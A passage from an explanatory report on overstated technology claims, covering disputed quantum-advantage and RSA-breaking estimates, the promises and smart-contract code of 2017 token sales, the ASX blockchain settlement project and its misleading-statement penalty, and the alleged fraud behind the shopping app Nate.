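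Other groups did simulate Sycamore's task on ordinary computers. In March 2021 Feng Pan and Pan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did it in five days on 60 graphics processors (GPUs), but their strings were closely related to one another, while Sycamore's were independent. That autumn a Chinese team using a new Sunway supercomputer cut the time to 304 seconds, but its strings weren't independent either. In November Pan and Zhang, with Keyang Chen, produced a million independent strings in 15 hours on 512 GPUs, with a better score than Sycamore's. By 2024 another Chinese group, using 1,432 GPUs, had done the task about seven times faster than Sycamore.

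Dividing each time by Sycamore's 200 seconds gives the speed-up that remained:

| Date | Ordinary computer | Time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Supercomputer (Google's estimate) | 10,000 years | 1.6 billion |
| October 2019 | Summit, using its disks (IBM's estimate) | 2.5 days | 1,080 |
| March 2021 | 60 GPUs, related strings | 5 days | 2,160 |
| Autumn 2021 | Sunway supercomputer, related strings | 304 seconds | 1.5 |
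| November 2021 | 512 GPUs | 15 hours | 270 |
| 2024 | 1,432 GPUs | a seventh of Sycamore's | 0.14 |

The figures vary widely because the computers differ so much in size. Sixty GPUs are a modest cluster, while Summit had more than 27,000. But the biggest drop, by a factor of about 1.5 million, came from IBM's estimate, made before anyone had run the simulation. *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (2023) puts the later algorithms at ten orders of magnitude faster than the ones Google had used, a larger factor than the speed-up Google first claimed.

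Sycamore's run still took 200 seconds, but the time an ordinary computer needed for the same task had fallen, as some of Google's collaborators had expected. Brooks Foxen, a graduate student on the project, told Signal Integrity Journal that better hardware and algorithms would probably reduce the 10,000 years, but that a lead of 1.5 billion times left plenty of room. Ordinary computers closed that lead in about five years.

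The next claim was already measured against the new baseline. In *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021), a Chinese team reported running a 56-qubit circuit in 1.2 hours and estimated that a supercomputer would need at least eight years. The implied speed-up of about 58,000 times was far below Google's original figure, even though the team thought its task was 100 to 1,000 times harder to simulate than Sycamore's.

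### Willow and Quantum Echoes

Google returned to the same task in December 2024 with Willow, a 105-qubit chip. It said Willow took under five minutes to do a calculation that would take Frontier, one of the fastest supercomputers, 10²⁵ years. This is a speed-up by a factor of about 10³⁰. Because of IBM's earlier reply, Google's estimate this time gave the supercomputer unrestricted, instant use of hard disks. The margin is so large that an improvement like the one that overtook Sycamore would barely reduce it. But no one can check the hardest circuit's output directly, and it is still a list of strings that nobody needs. Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum team, also wrote that the result lent credence to the idea that quantum computation happens in many parallel universes, which the experiment could not test.

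In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, which produces a number instead of a list of strings. The machine runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. This took about two hours on 65 qubits, and Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years, a claimed speed-up of 13,000 times. Google called the result "verifiable", meaning that another quantum computer of the same quality should get the same number. That's weaker than the word suggests, since a sceptic with only an ordinary computer still can't check the hardest cases, but the lists of strings couldn't be checked even by another quantum computer. Google also promoted the method as a way to study molecules and showed it working on two of them, in calculations small enough for ordinary computers. The claimed speed-up came from a separate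 experiment on random circuits, which a hurried reader of the headlines could easily have missed.

### D-Wave's magnets

D-Wave, a Canadian-founded company, makes quantum annealers, special-purpose machines that can't run Shor's algorithm. In March 2025 its researchers published a simulation of magnetic materials in Science. Science News' *A quantum computing milestone is immediately challenged by a supercomputer* summarised the claim as being that the simulation took minutes on D-Wave's machine and would take millions of years on an ordinary computer. Physics World's *D-Wave Systems claims quantum advantage, but some physicists are not convinced* noted that this would be the first quantum advantage on a practical physics problem. It also reported that two independent groups, at EPFL in Switzerland and the Flatiron Institute in New York, already disputed the claim. D-Wave's share price had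 almost tripled in a year, according to Scientific American.

D-Wave had compared its annealer with particular methods for simulating magnets, and the challengers used other methods. Makansi reviewed both replies and concluded that each reproduced some of D-Wave's results but neither refuted the main claim. In May 2026 the Flatiron group and colleagues at Boston University published their own paper in Science, announced under the headline *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of 'Quantum Supremacy'* (2026). According to Quantum Computing Report, D-Wave responded that the Flatiron method does not extend to the most complex arrangements of magnets or to all the quantities D-Wave's machine had measured.

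Both sides can be right about the cases they have in mind. D-Wave's claim was too broad if an ordinary computer can now simulate some of the magnets the company had called out of reach, but the word "overturns" in the rebuttal's headline is also too broad if the hardest of those magnets still can't be simulated that way.

### HSBC's bond prices

In September 2025 HSBC and IBM announced a gain of up to 34 per cent in predicting whether a customer would accept the bank's quoted price for a corporate bond. Unlike the other claims, this one was about accuracy rather than speed. The researchers ran past trading data through an IBM quantum processor, gave the transformed data to ordinary machine-learning models, and compared the predictions with those the same models made from the original data. When they simulated the transformation on an ordinary computer, without the quantum processor's errors,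 they found no comparable gain.

Aaronson, the computer scientist who had picked apart Microsoft's announcement that February, called the result a "qombie", a zombie claim of quantum advantage. His main objection was that the benefit disappeared when the quantum computer was simulated without noise. If quantum effects had produced the benefit, a perfect simulation should have done at least as well. A little noise sometimes helps a machine-learning model by discouraging it from memorising quirks of its training data, but a bank can get random numbers much more cheaply elsewhere. One of the many ways of preparing the data may also have happened to suit the period tested. The test lacked the comparison that mattered, with the best method HSBC could build on ordinary computers with the same effort.

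### Counting qubits

A buyer cannot rank quantum machines by qubit count alone. D-Wave's Advantage2 annealer has more than 4,400 qubits and Google's Willow has 105, but only Willow is a general-purpose quantum computer. IBM built a chip with 1,121 qubits in 2023 but has since run its main experiments on chips with at most 156, because these make fewer errors. Performance also depends on which qubits can interact directly, how fast the gates are and how long the machine can run before errors make the answer unusable.

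Several companies rate their machines with a combined score. IBM's "quantum volume" is based on the largest random circuit that a machine can run acceptably well, where the circuit has as many layers of gates as qubits. A circuit with 25 qubits and 25 layers gives a score of 2²⁵, or 33,554,432. Quantinuum, a maker of trapped-ion machines, announced that score in 2025. It sounds much more impressive than 25, but a laptop can simulate 25 qubits. IonQ, a competitor, prefers "algorithmic qubits", which it measures with a different set of circuits. Quantinuum objected that IonQ's rules let clever software raise the score without any improvement in the machine. Both companies have an interest in which measure is used, and neither score can be converted into the other.

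The term "logical qubit" is now used loosely. It normally means a reliable qubit made from many unreliable ones, whose errors the machine corrects during the calculation. In July 2026 IBM described a calculation on "70 logical qubits", but PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) points out that the machine only detected errors. The researchers discarded every run in which it found one, keeping 2,051 out of about 3.5 million. This works for a short calculation, but in a long one the chance of a run without errors becomes too small.

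### Error correction and the cost of breaking RSA

Willow's more important result got less prominence. Adding qubits to correct errors also adds more places for errors to occur, and on earlier machines the extra qubits mostly raised the error rate or barely lowered it. Google stored one logical qubit in square patches of physical qubits in three sizes, called distances 3, 5 and 7, and each step up cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. At distance 7, with about 100 physical qubits, the logical qubit failed about 0.14 per cent of the time in each round of correction. If the trend holds, ten more steps would cut this by a factor of 2.14¹⁰, or about 2,000, to less than one in a million, but each logical qubit would then need about 1,450 physical ones. That is a large overhead, but physicists had waited almost thirty years to see whether errors would shrink with size on real hardware, and Willow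 showed that they can.

Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 encryption have also shrunk. The encryption is safe only while no one can find the two prime factors of a 617-digit number. In 2019, Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that a quantum computer would need 20 million physical qubits and eight hours to find them. In May 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits and less than a week, assuming hardware of the same quality. The whole reduction in qubits came from better algorithms and error correction. Part of it was achieved by accepting a longer running time, since 20 million qubits for eight hours and a million qubits for a week both come to roughly 160 million qubit-hours. Needing fewer qubits still makes an attack more practical, because building more qubits is the main difficulty and an attacker can usually wait a week.

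Estimates of the quantum computer needed to break encryption fell again in 2026. In February, the Australian start-up Iceberg Quantum calculated that under 100,000 physical qubits might be enough for RSA-2048, if engineers can connect qubits that are far apart on the machine. A paper from Caltech and the company Oratomic lowered the estimate for breaking the different kind of encryption that protects Bitcoin. Online notes titled *Scott Aaronson* quote him as saying that, given this paper and one from Google, a machine with tens of thousands of qubits could be enough to break Bitcoin's encryption. These are all calculations about machines that no one has built. According to PostQuantum, Gidney's 2025 estimate requires about 1,400 logical qubits carrying out billions of reliable operations. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* (2026) describes a machine with 100 logical qubits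 and 100,000 gates as well beyond anything demonstrated, but still at least ten times too small to break encryption.

Quantum computers have actually factored only tiny numbers. A team at IBM and Stanford factored 15 with Shor's algorithm in 2001, and another group factored 21 in 2012, but both teams used what they knew about the answer to shorten their circuits. Most of the larger records since then relied on choosing numbers with a hidden pattern that made them easy to factor, or on having an ordinary computer do nearly all the work. In 2025 the cryptographers Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked these records in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer, an Abacus, and a Dog*. They used a VIC-20 from 1981 and a dog that barked three times, three being a factor of both 15 and 21. They also proposed serious rules for future claims, including that someone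 other than the experimenters should choose the numbers at random and keep the factors secret.

The joke describes the factoring records fairly but is a poor forecast. Factoring even slightly larger numbers than 15, without using prior knowledge of the factors, takes far more gates. The record may therefore hardly move while error correction improves, then rise quickly once logical qubits are good enough. Logical error rates and resource estimates give earlier warning of a threat to RSA.

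### IBM's year

In November 2025 IBM predicted that the wider research community would confirm the first cases of quantum advantage by the end of 2026. It also helped launch a public website where researchers post quantum results and others try to match them with ordinary computers. *Advantage trackers*, from Quantum Advantage Tracker, includes a puzzle with a checkable answer that took IBM 633 seconds on a quantum processor and 197 on an ordinary one. The firm BlueQubit solved it in 2,400 seconds on a single GPU.

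On 30 July 2026, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a 70-qubit calculation that took about 15 minutes and that, they said, ordinary computers could not do in any feasible time (IBM, 2026). "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," said Jay Gambetta, IBM's director of research. The summary of Live Science's report, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026), referred to "useful computations", though the main one was a form of random circuit sampling.

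To make their result easier to check, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, built most of the circuit from Clifford gates, which an ordinary computer can simulate easily. That let them measure how faithfully the machine ran it. They then made the circuit hard to simulate by inserting T gates only at points where the error-detecting qubits would not detect the change. The fidelity they had measured for the easy circuit therefore carried over to the hard one, minus a small allowance. They also wrote that better methods might yet simulate the circuit faster, but the press release omitted this caveat.

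Better methods appeared within a few weeks, in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* by Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026). Pan had also simulated Sycamore in 2021. The 70 qubits sat in a row, and the researchers worked along it from one end to the other instead of following all the qubits forward in time. This reduced the largest table of numbers they had to store to 2³⁵ entries, compared with 2⁷⁰ for the full state. On 256 GPUs they calculated the probabilities of all IBM's published strings in 37.3 minutes, compared with 16.1 minutes on the quantum computer. They estimated that producing strings of the same quality would take 10.6 minutes. Their probabilities also gave a fidelity of about 0.35, consistent with IBM's guarantee of at least 0.284. The simulation therefore confirmed that the quantum computer had worked as described, but also showed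 that ordinary computers could keep up.

IBM's team blocked this shortcut by joining the ends of the row into a ring, and added the three challengers as authors. The new circuit had 64 qubits and took 14.5 minutes. In November, Qiu and colleagues matched that time on eight GPUs, with a guaranteed fidelity of 0.908 against the quantum computer's 0.349. They also simulated an older 70-qubit circuit from the same project in 1,265 seconds. IBM's machine had taken 1,950 seconds, and the experimenters had estimated that ordinary methods would need up to 10²⁵ seconds, so the claimed speed-up fell from about 5 × 10²¹ to 0.65.

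Qiu and colleagues attributed the 64-qubit circuit's weakness to the error detection that made it checkable. Good error detection leaves few places early in a circuit where a T gate can go undetected, so only one of the 314 T gates came in the first 50 of the 73 layers. Late T gates make a circuit only slightly harder to simulate. Within a week IBM's team had posted a revision with 35 T gates in the first half. Qiu and colleagues' methods could not simulate it, but its guaranteed fidelity had fallen to 0.162.

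On the same day in July, IBM's partners Qedma and Algorithmiq each announced results on the physics of quantum systems. PostQuantum judged these claims more cautious than the publicity around them. In each case, several ordinary methods had disagreed with one another on the hardest versions of the problem. That is a reason to take the quantum answer seriously, but it doesn't rule out a better ordinary method. IBM's machines have also run the older kind of sampling, whose results can't be checked. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) reports a 78-qubit run that took 22 seconds and estimates that Frontier would need more than a million years to do the same, assuming unlimited memory.

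Some people have concluded from the refutations that the whole effort has failed. The philosopher Amit Hagar argued in July 2026 that, with the exception of Quantum Echoes, ordinary computers had matched every flagship claim within eighteen months, or theorists had shown that they could in principle. Aaronson, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, replied that simulating the deep circuits of about 100 qubits that Google and Quantinuum have run still looks hopeless with any known method. He also named some strong candidates for an advantage that others can check, including Quantum Echoes and simulations of electrons in two-dimensional materials. Aaronson has the stronger argument on sampling, because the simulations that overtook Sycamore and IBM's circuits don't carry over to the larger experiments. He was equally dismissive of the opposite belief, that quantum computers already offer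 plenty of useful advantages in finance and optimisation.

IBM predicted confirmation by others, which its own July announcement can't provide. At the time, the tracker still listed its entries as candidates that needed more testing, and two of the circuits have since lost their claimed advantage. The revised circuit still had its advantage in November, but researchers had spent much less time challenging it than they spent on Sycamore before its lead disappeared.

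## Cryptocurrency token sales and corporate blockchain projects

Many of the projects that sold cryptocurrency tokens in 2017 had only an idea and a document describing it, whereas the quantum companies had a machine before they announced what it could do. Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Coin-Operated Capitalism*, cite estimates that 453 token sales raised $6.6 billion that year, and that another 684 raised $17.5 billion in the first half of 2018. A few months later, the projects were worth a fraction of their earlier prices. Established companies also announced blockchain projects in these years, and one, at Australia's stock exchange, ended in a court case that made its internal records public.

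### How a token sale works

A token is an entry in a blockchain's record that only the holder of a secret digital key can transfer. Cohney and colleagues explain what might make one valuable by imagining a soft-drinks company that has a recipe but no money. It sells Colacoins instead of shares, and promises that its future vending machines will accept nothing else. If the drinks are popular, people will need Colacoins, and early buyers can sell theirs at a profit. The real projects offered services such as file storage or video streaming instead of vending machines.

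A sale usually starts with a white paper, in which the founders describe the product and say how many tokens there will be and how many they will keep. They then write a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that carries out fixed rules automatically. Most of the large sales in 2017 used the Ethereum blockchain, where a buyer sends ether, Ethereum's own currency, to the smart contract and gets tokens back. After the sale, when work on the product may hardly have begun, the founders try to persuade an exchange to list the token so that buyers can trade it.

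The founders therefore have the money before anyone can tell whether the product works. This is partly unavoidable, because the money is meant to pay for developing the product. But a venture capitalist would normally own part of the start-up, and might hold back some of the money until the founders met agreed targets. Token buyers usually own no part of the company and pay everything at once. In 2017 it was also unclear what legal claim, if any, a disappointed buyer had.

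Promoters argued that code would protect buyers better than the law. A smart contract can cap the number of tokens or lock up the founders' share for years, so buyers don't have to trust the founders to keep to those limits. Anyone who can read the code can check whether it enforces them.

### Promises and code

Cohney and colleagues examined fifty of the largest token sales of 2017, which together raised about $2.6 billion. They compared what the founders had told buyers with what the smart contracts did.

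A limit on supply matters to buyers because new tokens dilute the old ones. Someone with a million tokens out of 100 million owns 1 per cent of the supply, but only half that if the founders create another 100 million. Some founders also promised to "burn", or destroy, tokens, which makes the remaining ones scarcer. Others promised vesting, under which insiders get their tokens gradually and so have a reason to stay and finish the work. The researchers could read the code of 45 projects:

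| Promise | Projects that made it | Projects whose code enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on supply | 40 | 29 |
| Burning tokens | 19 | 12 |
| Vesting for insiders | 36 | 11 |

The messaging company Kik planned a currency called Kin and was to receive 30 per cent of the tokens in quarterly instalments. The code implemented that vesting schedule. The white paper set out a much more elaborate schedule for the 60 per cent that was to go to a foundation, but the researchers found no code for it. Whoever held the key to the relevant contract controlled those tokens.

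Twelve of the fifty projects had code that let someone change the token's rules after the sale, and eight of the twelve had not told buyers. Polybius, which proposed to build a digital bank, had said that changes would require a two-thirds vote of token holders, but its code let the contract's owner replace the rules after three days for everyone who had not opted out. The team later released a different product from the one in its white paper, and blamed a European regulation that had come out years before the sale.

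If an undisclosed power to change the rules also counts as a mismatch, 35 of the 49 projects that the researchers could score had at least one. That doesn't mean that 35 projects cheated their buyers, because a company can lock up its founders' tokens with an ordinary contract, and a white paper that promised vesting did not necessarily say that code would enforce it. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have missed some code, and the largest sales are not typical of the rest. But the results are hard to reconcile with the promoters' general claim that code had made trust unnecessary, since buyers in most of the projects that promised vesting still had to trust the founders or the courts.

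Buyers seem not to have minded or noticed when a token's code did not enforce its founders' vesting promises. Tokens whose founders promised vesting had better returns than the others, but returns did not differ consistently between those whose code enforced the promise and those whose code did not. Hardly anyone checked the code, although it was the only part of a sale that a stranger could have verified before paying. Of the five most popular English-language sites that rated token sales, four did not analyse the code and the fifth gave it little attention.

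By January 2019, eleven of the fifty projects had not released even an early test version or a demonstration. Some late projects eventually launched. Filecoin, a file-storage network, had released neither code nor tokens when Cohney and colleagues did their audit, but it launched in October 2020.

### Exaggeration and survival

In *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard*, Momtaz (2021) used language-analysis software to study white papers and found that founders systematically exaggerated. Those who exaggerated raised more money in less time, but once their tokens were trading, the price tended to fall and the project became more likely to fail. Momtaz (2019), a summary of an earlier version covering 495 token sales, also reported that these tokens had unusually volatile prices at first, which gradually settled as buyers learned what they had bought.

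Momtaz argues that each buyer has too little at stake to spend time checking a white paper. Once trading starts, the price combines what all the buyers know, and anyone can see it. This may be right, but the figures don't show that exaggeration caused the failures. Founders with weak projects have more reason to exaggerate, and many of those projects might have failed even if their white papers hadn't exaggerated. The price also corrects too late to help the original buyers, because the founders already have their money.

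Momtaz expects the market price to reflect all the information that buyers have, but Cohney and colleagues found that it failed to reflect a good deal of the information in the code. Both can be true, because a trader can notice that a product is late or that nobody uses it without reading the smart contract.

In *Trust, but verify*, Wei, Phua and colleagues studied dated snapshots of 5,935 token sales and concluded that issuers strategically misrepresented their offerings to screen for naive investors. A crude falsehood can help with this because careful people leave when they spot it, and those who remain are easier to cheat.

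*Initial Coin Offerings*, by Sabrina Howell, Marina Niessner and David Yermack (2020), examined what happened to the companies behind more than 1,500 token sales that had raised $12.9 billion. It measured success by whether the issuer hired staff and avoided failure. Issuers did better if they had disclosed more, committed themselves credibly to the project and shown other signs of quality. Listing a token on an exchange also led to more hiring later. The study used a statistical method meant to separate this effect from the tendency of exchanges to list better projects.

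Token sales could fund real businesses, and honest disclosure gave some indication of which would last. Staff numbers are a better measure of progress than a token's price, although a company can employ many people for years without making anything customers want.

### Blockchain announcements by listed companies

A listed company could profit from the boom without selling any tokens. On 21 December 2017 Long Island Iced Tea, a small American drinks company, announced it would change its name to Long Blockchain. It said it would look for blockchain businesses to invest in or work with, but it had no agreement with any. Its shares nearly tripled that day. The company later dropped a plan to buy Bitcoin-mining machines, and Nasdaq delisted its shares in 2018. The blockchain business never started operating, and in 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission revoked the registration of the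 company's shares.

Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco and two colleagues found milder versions of this reaction at other companies. They searched for "blockchain", "bitcoin" and "cryptocurrency" in 8-Ks, the forms on which American listed companies report important events, from January 2009 to June 2018. *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, their account on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that 224 companies filed 736 such forms, and that 82 of those companies had the data the study needed. The researchers read each company's first announcement and classed it as "existing" if the company had a track record in blockchain or a significant commitment to it, and otherwise as "speculative". Speculative announcements tended to be vague and often appeared in news about future plans or a change of directors. Existing ones were more often about a product or an acquisition.

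Of the companies that announced blockchain activities in filings, 77 per cent made speculative announcements, and these companies drove the surge in filings as Bitcoin rose in 2017. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019) reports that their shares rose in the seven days around the announcement and then lost most of the gain within 30 days. The rise was larger when Bitcoin was doing well. Shares in companies with an existing blockchain business hardly moved.

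Cheng and colleagues think investors reacted less to companies that already had a blockchain product because those companies had probably told people about it before filing the form, so the share price already reflected the news. This is a better explanation than that investors preferred empty plans to real products. The quick reversal in the speculative companies' share prices is stronger evidence that investors made a mistake. If they had learned something lasting about those companies, the shares should have kept more of the gain.

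Two other studies found reactions of different sizes. Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2019), in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation*, found that shares in companies that invested in blockchain technology rose by almost 13 per cent on average at the first public news, then fell back over the next three months. The results differed sharply according to how credible the investment was. *I am a blockchain too*, which covers 713 announcements worldwide, puts the average gain on the day at about 5 per cent, after allowing for movements in the wider market. The gains were larger for American companies, small companies and speculative announcements. Much of the difference between the two averages may come from which companies the researchers included and how many days they counted, but all three groups found that shares jumped on such announcements.

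### The Australian Securities Exchange

A system called CHESS settles share trades in Australia and records the new owners. The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) has run it since about 1994. In January 2016 ASX chose the American start-up Digital Asset to design a possible replacement using distributed ledger technology, a type of shared record-keeping that includes blockchains. In December 2017 it confirmed that it would go ahead with the project. The new system was supposed to start in April 2021, and brokers and software companies spent a lot of money preparing their own systems for it.

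Most of what outsiders know about the next four years comes from *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v ASX Limited (No 2)* (Markovic, 2026), a Federal Court judgment that based its account on facts agreed between ASX and the companies regulator, ASIC. In March 2020, as the pandemic began, ASX announced a delay. In October it set a new date of April 2023 and published a plan. Under the plan, a test system for software providers would open at the end of November 2021, and a second, for brokers and other CHESS users, in April 2022. ASX told the industry that the first test system would have all its components when it opened.

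In mid-2021, Digital Asset began delivering code late. ASX still opened the first test system on 30 November, but without some of the promised features. A few days earlier, the project's steering group had decided to treat it as "effectively a 'beta' version". ASX had therefore met the milestone's date by reducing its requirements. The missing work still had to be done before April 2023, in less time than planned.

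In early December Digital Asset proposed to deliver the complete application, running at full speed, in November 2022, the month in which ASX had planned for users to be finishing their tests. ASX rejected the schedule but did not get a better one. On 21 December its managers rated the project red overall on a scale of red, amber and green. One official meaning of red was that the steering group or project director saw "a material threat to project outcomes".

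On 9 February 2022 the directors of ASX and related companies met, noted the red status and asked the managers about it. The managers replied that Digital Asset's chief executive had verbally promised to deliver the software for the second test system by mid-March or early April, so they thought it accurate to call the project "on track". After the meeting, someone added a sentence to a press release about the retirement of ASX's chief executive, Dominic Stevens. The new sentence described the project as "progressing well, with the fully integrated industry test environment open and operating successfully". Stevens replied that the release "looks good", and ASX published it on 10 February.

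The managers had some basis for what they said. The first test system was open, and they told the directors that it had been more stable than expected. Managers also use a red label partly to get senior people's attention, and can do so while still hoping to meet the deadline. But brokers reading the press release could not have known that the only new grounds for optimism were a verbal promise from Digital Asset, a supplier that had been late for months, or that ASX was planning to open the second test system with features missing. Even if Digital Asset kept its promise, the missing features would move more work towards the end of the schedule.

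On 28 March, about six weeks later, ASX announced that further delay was very likely. It then hired the consultancy Accenture to review the software. According to ASIC (2024), Accenture found significant challenges with the design and with its ability to meet ASX's requirements. On 17 November 2022 ASX paused the project and wrote off between A$245 million and A$255 million of its own costs before tax, a figure that excludes what others had spent.

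ASIC sued in August 2024, alleging that ASX had misled the market on 10 February 2022 by conveying that the project was following its published plan, on track for April 2023 and progressing well. The case settled on 15 June 2026 without a full trial. ASX (2026) admitted that "progressing well" was misleading, and ASIC dropped the other two allegations. The court therefore made no finding that ASX broke the law with its more specific claim that the project was on track.

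On 3 July 2026 Markovic declared that ASX's opinion had not been reasonable, and ordered ASX to pay a A$20.5 million penalty and A$3 million towards ASIC's costs. The penalty is about a twelfth of the write-off and came more than four years after the statement. ASIC's *ASX ordered to pay $20.5 million penalty for misleading conduct* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that ASX, as a gatekeeper for the financial system, "should have been setting a benchmark" for accuracy in its own announcements.

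The case is good evidence about ASX's statements but weaker evidence about blockchains. Large computing projects often run late whatever technology they use, and Digital Asset's failure to put enough people on this one would have caused trouble with an ordinary database too. The ledger may also have caused some of the problems. In its reports that winter, Digital Asset said it had not settled how to meet the message speed requirements, and a system in which several computers keep matching records must do extra work for each message. The agreed facts don't show how much each cause contributed.

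In November 2023, ASX announced that its second attempt would use an existing product from Tata Consultancy Services instead of a distributed ledger. The first release, which handles clearing, went live on 20 April 2026. Settlement and the register of owners are to follow in a second release.

### TradeLens

IBM and the shipping company Maersk had more success with their software. In 2018 they launched TradeLens, a blockchain on which shipping lines, ports and customs offices could share documents and follow containers. Several of Maersk's biggest rivals joined, and the system handled real shipments. On 29 November 2022, less than two weeks after ASX paused its project, the partners announced they would close it. Maersk said they had built "a viable platform" but had not achieved the industry-wide cooperation it needed to support itself financially.

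ASX's project failed before anyone could use it, whereas TradeLens had real customers but too few who would pay. A shared record is worth much more when nearly everyone uses it, and a shipping line has an obvious reason to hesitate before putting its data on a system that a competitor helped set up. The blockchain was meant to ease that worry by giving no single company control of the record, but it could not change who owned the business or who would profit if it succeeded.

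### What people did use

Stablecoins are probably the most widely used cryptocurrency product apart from Bitcoin. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one dollar, usually by holding a dollar's worth of cash or government debt for each token. The United States passed a law to regulate stablecoin issuers in July 2025, and the total value of stablecoins rose above $300 billion that October. People use them to trade other cryptocurrencies, to send money abroad and to hold dollars in countries where the local currency is losing value.

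Totals for stablecoin transfers can be very misleading. The consultancy McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated in early 2026 that about $35 trillion a year was moving through stablecoins, but that only around $390 billion of this, or roughly 1 per cent, was ordinary payments such as wages, remittances and bills between companies. Most of the rest was trading and transfers between accounts with the same owner. Even so, $390 billion in payments suggests that stablecoins are useful to some people. They have not always held their value, however. TerraUSD, which relied on a trading scheme with a sister token instead of dollar reserves, collapsed in May 2022.

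Exchange-traded funds that hold Bitcoin have also attracted many buyers. American regulators approved the first ones in January 2024, and by 2025 they held more than $100 billion. An investor can buy shares in one through an ordinary broker without managing a digital key. The funds are a useful financial product, but their popularity shows demand for Bitcoin as an investment rather than for blockchain technology, which their investors never need to use.

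These successes count against the view, common after the crash, that the technology had no use except speculation. But they didn't fulfil the promises of 2017. Someone who bought a token for an unbuilt storage network gained nothing when a different company issued a good stablecoin.

### Why a token's price says little about progress

Promoters often pointed to a rising price as proof that a project was working. A simple calculation shows how weak the connection can be. If a token is useful only for buying a service, then

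total value of the tokens = yearly spending on the service ÷ times each token changes hands in a year

If customers spend $10 million a year on a service using its tokens, and each token changes hands 20 times a year, the tokens need to be worth only $500,000 in total. The fifty projects that Cohney and colleagues studied had a combined paper value of $7.0 billion when they sold their tokens. To support that value at the same rate of turnover, customers would have had to spend $140 billion a year on the projects' services, several of which did not exist. If each token changed hands only five times a year, customers would still have had to spend $35 billion. This calculation doesn't apply to tokens that carried a right to a share of profits, but the price of most tokens depended on what buyers expected others to pay for them later.

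That bet depended heavily on Bitcoin. Cohney and colleagues found that the tokens' prices and trading volumes closely followed Bitcoin's, even though the projects had little in common with Bitcoin or with one another. A rise in Bitcoin's price does not make a storage network better at storing files. Blockchains also did not become less capable in December 2026, when Bitcoin fell sharply on news of weaknesses in encryption, although that news was relevant to the security of some of them.

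During 2022 Filecoin's token lost about nine-tenths of its value, while the amount of data that customers stored on the network grew several times over. This growth somewhat overstates demand, because the network rewarded storage companies for accepting customers' data, and much of the storage was free. Even so, the token's price was a poor measure of how much the network was used. Price is even less informative for stablecoins, which are supposed to stay at a dollar however many people use them.

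Researchers have also tended to study what was easiest to measure. In a later paper on investors in token projects, Momtaz noted a growing number of studies of the financial performance of token sales but very little research on how the businesses performed. Anyone can download token prices at any time, but finding out whether products work requires examining projects one at a time.

Token sellers and blockchain companies mostly made promises, which are harder to test than claims of scientific results. When Microsoft said it had eight topological qubits, the statement was already true or false, whether or not outsiders had the data to check it. A promise such as "We will build a decentralised bank" could not yet be true or false. Failure to deliver didn't prove dishonesty, since an honest founder could work hard and still fail, and a dishonest founder could always say that the product needed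 another year. Hardly any white papers specified a result that would count as failure.

Parts of these promises could still be checked immediately. A white paper's promise that the smart contract capped the token supply was a claim about existing code, which a buyer with the right skills could have tested in an afternoon. ASX's statement that its project was "progressing well" was also a claim about the present, and the papers for its own board meeting contained the evidence against it.

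## Startups that sold human work as AI

US authorities accuse Albert Saniger of lying to investors about his start-up, Nate, which made a shopping app that supposedly used AI to place orders. They allege that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Customers were already using the app, whereas most token sellers had yet to build the products they promised. If the authorities are right, this was an extreme case of AI washing, which means presenting a product or company as using AI more, or better, than it does.

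### Nate

Saniger founded Nate in 2018. A shopper who found trainers on a retailer's website could tap "buy" in the app, and Nate would choose the size, fill in the address and card details and confirm the order. This is hard to automate because shops arrange their pages differently. Gizmodo's *CEO Faces Fraud Charge After AI Shopping App Allegedly Found Using Humans* quotes the technology news site The Information, which reported that the software also had to find the right buttons without being blocked by bot-detecting trackers.

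Prosecutors charged Saniger with fraud in April 2025, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him over the same conduct. He has pleaded not guilty, so the authorities' account of what he said and knew remains an allegation.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger told one fund in Nate's first funding round that neural networks, a form of AI, processed orders in an average of ten seconds. In February 2020 an employee of another venture capital fund asked him how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied that the success rate was between 93 and 97 per cent, and "above 99%" for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time. Within five weeks the two funds had each invested $4 million.

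Saniger qualified his reply oddly, telling the fund to look at "the automation piece only" and to assume that Nate's users represented the entire world. But the question was about human involvement, and no investor would ordinarily take "above 99%" to mean almost no automation, even if Saniger was describing how the software performed under ideal conditions, as his lawyers might argue.

In the first half of 2021 Nate raised about $34 million more, bringing the total to over $42 million. The SEC says that on 11 June an employee confirmed to Saniger in a workplace chat that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month he sold $3 million of his own shares to an investor.

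The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which summarises the indictment, says that Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that the technology never consistently completed purchases. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre did the work instead. *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) reports that Nate set up a second centre in Romania after a natural disaster in the Philippines left it with a backlog.

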